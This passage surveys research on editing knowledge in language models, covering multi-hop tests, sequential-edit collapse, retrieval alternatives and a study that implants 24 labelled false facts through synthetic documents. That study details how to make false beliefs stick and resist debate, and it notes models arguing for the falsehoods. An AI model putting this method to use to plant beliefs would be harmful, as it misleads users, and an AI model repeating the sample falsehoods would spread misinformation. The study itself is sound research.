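| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Story method, trained on direct questions | 98.2% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
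| Story method, trained on multi-hop questions | 99.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

AlphaEdit's model answered 96.5% of the original edit questions correctly but could hardly use the new facts. This is probably because AlphaEdit and similar methods tie the new value to a key, the activation at the subject's last token. The question "Who leads the government of the country where Wembley Stadium stands?" does not contain the words "the UK", so the key for "the UK" may never enter the edited layer.

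Fine-tuning on direct questions already reached 86.5%, although Gao and colleagues stress the benefit of training on multi-hop questions. The multi-hop training helped more when the model had to combine several new facts.

### When the right consequence is undefined

These tests assume that somebody knows what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one of these options. Similarly, an edit that moves the British prime minister out of 10 Downing Street doesn't determine a single correct new address.

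The consequences that should follow from an edit also depend on prior beliefs, because two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same news if they started with different views. A tester would need to know what the model treated as true before the edit. Many consequences are also only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

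The argument is strongest against scoring the remote consequences of false edits. One CounterFact edit puts Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow but doesn't specify whether the university moved there or had always been there, and each version implies a different history. Other consequences are clear, since an edit that changes who the prime minister is also changes the prime minister's birthplace to that of the new person.

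To get a test with known answers, Hase and colleagues invented a world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences in which one property makes another more likely, such as a person's school and occupation, and trained a model with 83 million weights on them. A Bayesian calculation then gives the exact probability of every consequence. For a person $s$, a school $o_u$ and an occupation $o_d$,

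$$p(o_d\mid s)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid o_u)\,p(o_u\mid s)$$

Suppose that after an edit there is a 95% probability that someone attended an architecture school, where 70% of graduates become architects, and a 5% probability that they attended the school from before the edit, where 10% do. The probability that the person is an architect should then be $0.95\times0.7+0.05\times0.1=0.67$.

Fine-tuning with rank-one changes to the model's MLP layers made every intended edit successfully. But when an edit should have changed the most likely consequence, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. In one example, editing a woman's school should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change.

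The failure may be partly due to the model rather than the edit. Even before editing, the model gave incompatible probabilities to logically related sentences, so it had probably memorized them separately. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

### Edits in models that reason first

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives an edit more chances to fail. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits on Vision-R1, a model that answers questions about pictures and writes its reasoning between fixed markers. None of its outputs kept this format after fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE edits, and only 0.5% did after GRACE edits. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, preserved the format in 85.5% of outputs.

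When the new fact was given in the prompt, however, the model often rejected it in its written reasoning. In one case, the picture showed the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, and the new fact named the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model identified the library, noted the contradiction and kept its original answer.

The team counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the new fact. When they asked the question about a different picture of the same subject, putting the new facts in the prompt worked 57.2% of the time if the picture was compatible with them and 10.8% if it was not. The lower figure partly reflects good judgement, because refusing to call a Mexican library an Oxford college is not a defect.

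GRACE failed in another way, correcting the answer for one photograph of a building but not for a different photograph of the same building. All these failures did not show up under teacher forcing because it scores the answer tokens without letting the model reason. In the worst case, WISE's score under teacher forcing was 99 points higher than its success rate when the model reasoned freely.

### Implanting 24 false facts

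Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how closely an implanted fact comes to resemble one that a model learned in ordinary training, which they call *belief depth*. They chose 24 false facts in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
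| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the team wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it holds. The description can settle some of the questions Hase and colleagues raise, such as whether the new law of gravity changes the length of the Earth's year.

The team then implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the team kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, which confines weight changes to little-used directions, they broke the description into single-sentence edits. For *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model wrote 40,000 documents supporting the false fact, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The team then fine-tuned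 Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Their tests of generality used tasks that involved the false fact without asking for it directly. If the false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, the team told the model that its recent training had contained something false and that it should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

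Facts implanted by prompting generalized well, but models abandoned them under pressure. AlphaEdit did badly on both generality and resistance to pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents used most of the implanted facts in new tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade Claude that they were true.

AlphaEdit's failure is weaker evidence about simple edits, because the method links a short subject to a short object and many of these stories don't fit that form. Writing more versions of each sentence didn't consistently help. The events from after the training data ends are also an easy group, because the true events were surprising and the unedited model already tended to favour the false versions.

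### Inside the model

The team also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. After either prompting or document training, the probe mostly classified the implanted statement as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the egregious facts. Prompting passed this test even though its effects did not hold up in debate, so the probe alone is a poor measure of how firmly a fact is implanted.

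In a harder test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model and also used 20 subjects it had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects to tell false statements from true ones, then tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed every false event from after the training data ended and three of the five earlier ones.

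However, the model does not necessarily reject a statement that the probe can pick out. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on traces of that style.

### Why varied documents worked

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the description. Using more prompts made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but greatly improved results on indirect consequences and estimates. A paraphrase repeats the fact in nearly the same setting, whereas a recipe, an oven manual and a news story each require the model to connect it with something else. Gao and colleagues' results on questions that combine several new facts support the same conclusion.

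Realism mattered much less. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing names and institutions, had little effect. Documents worked better when they stated the fact clearly and agreed with the description in every detail. Even a warning at the top that the document was false weakened the implant only for egregious facts. The implant failed for all the facts only when the team trained the model on chats with an instruction to pretend the fact was true, then tested it without that instruction.

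More reasoning did not lead the model to reject the false facts either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Its answers agreed with the false fact about as often as before, and it changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they have learned, and that future training could change this.

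### Where the documents failed

Document training was weakest on facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text about it. The probability that the unedited model assigned to a false fact predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it.

The method also needs far more text than ROME, which needs one sentence. The main runs used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, which cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The edit usually began to work somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set many times worked just as well, but for one egregious fact, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered agreement from 80% to 50%.

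Training on so much text about one subject also made models bring it up where it did not belong. After learning a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, a model might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Two changes to the training data reduced this: mixing in ordinary web pages, and starting every synthetic document with a fixed marker so that the model learned to raise the subject mainly after the marker. The edited models still mentioned their implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

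## What repeated edits do to the rest of the model

An edit can damage abilities unrelated to its subject, such as arithmetic or writing readable text. A single edit occasionally does this, but more often the damage builds up over a sequence of edits.

### Sudden and gradual collapse

In 2024, Yang, Sun and colleagues showed in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit can sometimes ruin a language model. In the same year, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* how a model given a long sequence of edits slowly loses earlier edits and other knowledge, then loses nearly everything at once.

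Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. The table shows how often the model gave the new answers after successive zsRE edits.

| Edits made | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
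| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |

ROME's performance declines between 10 and 50 edits. MEMIT still works at 500 edits but fails completely by 1,000, so a test that stopped at 500 would have missed the failure.

Yang and colleagues traced the single-edit failures to a fault in ROME's code in *The Fall of ROME* (2024). The code used the key averaged over random preceding texts, $\bar k$, in one part of the formula and the key without any preceding text, $k$, in the others:

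$$\Delta=\frac{(v_*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The two keys are usually similar. But a transformer's activations at the first token of a text are unusual, so when the subject is that token, the keys can be almost at right angles. The denominator is then close to zero, which makes the update very large. For example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, $\bar k=(1,0)$ and $k=(0.05,1)$. The denominator is 0.05, so an edit that moves the output for $k$ by 1 moves the output for $\bar k$ by 20.

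R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, uses the same key throughout, but damage still accumulates. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) compared methods on sequences of zsRE edits. ROME and R-ROME both scored about 4% on reliability, while the unedited model scored 28%.

Updates that do little harm individually can still add up to a large change. If 100 updates of size 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a size of about 10, but if they all point the same way, it is 100. As the edited matrix grows, its layer adds more to the hidden state and can outweigh the contributions of other layers. RECT therefore discards part of each update, and PRUNE shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated change. AlphaEdit instead restricts the directions of the change.

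Li and colleagues compared these remedies after 8,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B in batches of 20. Reliability was 0% for MEMIT, 11% for RECT, 12% for PRUNE and 87% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit, which restricts the direction of weight changes, did far better than the methods that restrict their size, but it scored 0% on Mistral-7B.

### Small disturbances in weak directions

Ren and colleagues propose a more general cause. They recorded a layer's hidden activations for $n=100{,}000$ texts, subtracted the average, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions $u_k$ along which the activations vary. The typical size of the signal along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_k$ is the singular value. If an edit shifts the activations by $\Delta h$, its component along $u_k$ is $c_k=u_k^\top\Delta h$. The *relative change* compares the two:

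$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction has a singular value of 537.5 and the weakest has $7.16\times10^{-6}$. Suppose an edit shifts the activations by 0.01 along each:

$$R_{\text{strong}}=\frac{316\times0.01}{537.5}\approx0.006,\qquad R_{\text{weak}}=\frac{316\times0.01}{7.16\times10^{-6}}\approx440{,}000$$

The same shift is negligible in one direction but much larger than the signal in the other. If later edits cause shifts in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to their number.

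The argument assumes that the model uses some directions very weakly, that one edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits. Ren and colleagues present the argument as a hypothesis that could be proved wrong, and do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning.

Their measurements support the first assumption better than the conclusion. After a single MEMIT edit, $R_k$ exceeded 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 20, yet the model worked after hundreds of edits. MEND, which edits the last layers, pushed $R_k$ above 1 in at most 14 directions of any layer it edited, but the model collapsed within ten edits. Nearly all of the average $R_k$ in layer 20 comes from one direction, whose ordinary signal is so weak that it may be rounding error.

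ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit disturbed layers 10 to 30 by average amounts that matched to two decimal places, such as 2.71 in layer 20 and 9.00 in layer 30. Three different updates are unlikely to match so closely, so something common to the measurements may have produced much of the disturbance. The paper doesn't explain the match.

During editing, a larger $R_k$ was associated with lower reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Both $R_k$ and damage tend to grow with the number of edits, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

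The evidence is clearer for the strong directions. Ren and colleagues measured how closely the ten strongest directions in layer 30 aligned before and after editing, where 1 means full alignment. Under ROME, alignment was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, which closely follows the fall in reliability. Under AlphaEdit, it was still 0.97 after 1,000 edits. Collapse therefore coincides with the loss of the model's strongest directions, whether or not it begins in the weak ones.

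### Representation shattering

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied the damage in a model small enough to inspect. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three different rings and defined eight relations on each ring, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these relations. The model's internal representations of the entities also formed rings.

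When the team used ROME to give one entity a new neighbour, the edit distorted the representations of many other entities and sometimes destroyed the ring. They call this *representation shattering*. The shattering was worse when the new neighbour was further along the ring from the old one. The team saw similar distortion in pretrained Llama and Mamba models, whose representations of the days of the week also form a ring.

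Both accounts explain how a local change to the weights can have wide effects. In Ren's account, the damage depends on how large the disturbance is compared with the ordinary signal, whatever the fact is about, while in Nishi's it depends on how badly the new fact fits the structure the model has learned. Moving an entity along the ring also contradicts its other relations, since the neighbour two steps away should change too. One could test the two accounts against each other by making near and distant edits that disturb the activations equally.

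### Reasoning before and after

Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tested it on problems unrelated to the edits. The mathematics score in the table is the average across five test sets. The general score is the average across GPQA-Diamond, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, which contain mainly science and other academic questions.

| Method | Mathematics: 10 edits | 100 edits | General: 10 edits | 100 edits |
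|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| ROME | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 45.1% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 53.9% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 52.9% |

The first three methods clearly collapsed. But Ren and colleagues' conclusion that weight edits consistently damage core abilities is too broad, because 100 AlphaEdit edits lowered the averages by less than 1.5 points. RECT's mathematics score after ten edits may also be wrong, since two of the five test sets have the same score, 33.02%.

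Even when an edit leaves a model's reasoning intact, that reasoning can lead it away from the edited answer. After one edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, the model's output began with "Dagobert?", went on to question that name, and ended with the Frankish king Clovis I, which was neither the edited answer nor the correct one.

### Retrieval instead of editing

The main comparison included Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which changes no weights. SCR is a form of retrieval-augmented generation that filters the retrieved facts before putting them in the prompt. Three of the study's five authors had developed SCR.

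Ren and colleagues applied ten editing methods and SCR to several models. The models generated answers without teacher forcing, and a language model judged the answers. The table gives selected results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full zsRE sequence of more than 1,000 edits. *Portability* is how often the model correctly answers questions related to an edit, such as the reverse of the edited question.

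| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 5.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 2.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

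SCR had the highest average across the four scores on every model and both sets of factual edits. Its lead was largest on portability, probably because the model can use a fact in the prompt for reasoning however the question is worded. But after single edits to Qwen3-14B, ROME gave the new answer 68% of the time and SCR 49%.

The locality column shows the percentage of correct answers, which is why the unedited model scores only 14.3%. When Ren and colleagues instead measured how many answers to unrelated questions stayed exactly the same after sequential editing, AlphaEdit scored 1%, SCR 46%, WISE 67% and GRACE 100%. Retrieval does not change the weights, but it can still change an answer by adding an irrelevant fact to the prompt.

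Over the full sequence of edits, the weight-edited models did no better than SCR alone, even when given the same retrieved facts. AlphaEdit with retrieval reached 82% reliability. ROME and MEMIT with retrieval stayed at zero because a collapsed model can't use the facts in its prompt.

Retrieval adds time to every question. With 1,000 stored facts, SCR took 1.75 seconds per question and the AlphaEdit model took 0.83, but AlphaEdit also needed 14 seconds to make each edit. At those speeds, the time AlphaEdit saves on questions makes up for the editing time after about 15,000 questions.

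Jung and colleagues' method, LightEdit, addresses two weaknesses of retrieval. A trained selector checks whether each retrieved fact is relevant to the question, and if none is, the unedited model answers. When a fact is relevant, LightEdit lowers the probability of the old answer's first token, so the model is less likely to give that answer. On zsRE, LightEdit scored 95% on reliability, 95% on generality and 99.7% on locality, compared with 91%, 57% and 38% for AlphaEdit.

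### Editors built for long sequences

Ren and colleagues did not test the editors with the longest reported runs of edits. Li and colleagues report that RLEdit, their hypernetwork trained on whole sequences of edits, still works after more than 20,000 edits. In their main comparison, which used 8,000 edits, reliability on zsRE was 89% for LLaMA-3-8B, 84% for Gemma-2-9B and 71% for Mistral-7B. They also found that general abilities, measured on six language tasks, were close to the original model's after 3,000 edits. They did not test multi-hop questions.

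Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, claim two million edits. For each edit, UltraEdit records a hidden state $h_i$ and the gradient at the same place, then standardizes both with a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. The standardized gradient, rescaled, becomes the desired change in output $v_i$. With the hidden states as the rows of $H$ and the desired changes as the rows of $V$, the weight change for a batch is

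$$\Delta=(H^\top H+I)^{-1}H^\top V$$

MALMEN solves the same kind of least-squares problem. The running statistics keep the updates on a stable scale as the model changes. Reliability averaged 84% across three models and 20,000 zsRE edits. It fell to 36% without the standardization, and to 1% when the team stopped updating the statistics.

The table shows UltraEdit's results on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. UltraEditBench is a set of more than two million questions that the team generated from Wikidata.

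| Test | Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 20,000 | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| zsRE | 100,000 | 87.8% | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| UltraEditBench | 20,000 | 85.7% | 81.3% | 68.7% |
| UltraEditBench | 2,000,000 | 83.5% | 79.1% | 78.1% |

RLEdit scored 91.3% on reliability after the same 20,000 zsRE edits, slightly higher than UltraEdit, so a rival team's test also supports RLEdit's claim. These runs made far more edits than it takes for ROME and MEMIT to collapse, which is evidence against the idea that every weight edit brings a model closer to collapse.

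The UltraEdit results leave open how much of the model survives two million edits. Gu and colleagues found almost no change on four general tasks after 20,000 edits, but did not test general abilities after two million. Locality on UltraEditBench rose by nine points between 20,000 and two million edits. Locality is meant to measure what an edit leaves alone, so it shouldn't improve with more editing. The score probably also rises when the model learns the style of the questions. In the tests of surface compliance, UltraEdit scored far lower when the model wrote freely than with teacher forcing, after only 1,000 corrections. Nobody has shown that two million edits would pass the stricter test of free writing.

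Some lifelong editors, such as HoReN and WISE, keep the original weights and add to them. For models that take pictures as well as text, *ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate copy of one matrix and uses it only for inputs that resemble a past edit. It removes from each update the part that lies along directions used by earlier edits, and the researchers report stable results over 1,000 edits. Each edit can block up to two more directions, one for the picture and one for the text, so a long enough sequence of dissimilar edits would leave no room for new ones.

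### When retrieval is not enough

Retrieval works when the correction is a statement the model can read and the right statement can be identified from the question. Neither condition holds for the small Qwen model with the reasoning loop, because there was no missing fact to look up. An image classifier that fails on snowy roads cannot read a written correction.

Instructions in the prompt can change some behaviours, as the system prompt against sexist answers did. But anyone who downloads the weights can leave out a prompt or a retrieval store, just as they can leave out a filter on an image generator.

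A model may need only a few corrections of behaviour, and the collapse after hundreds of factual edits is little evidence of how they will affect it. Even a few corrections can interfere with each other, as UCE's successive style removals did.
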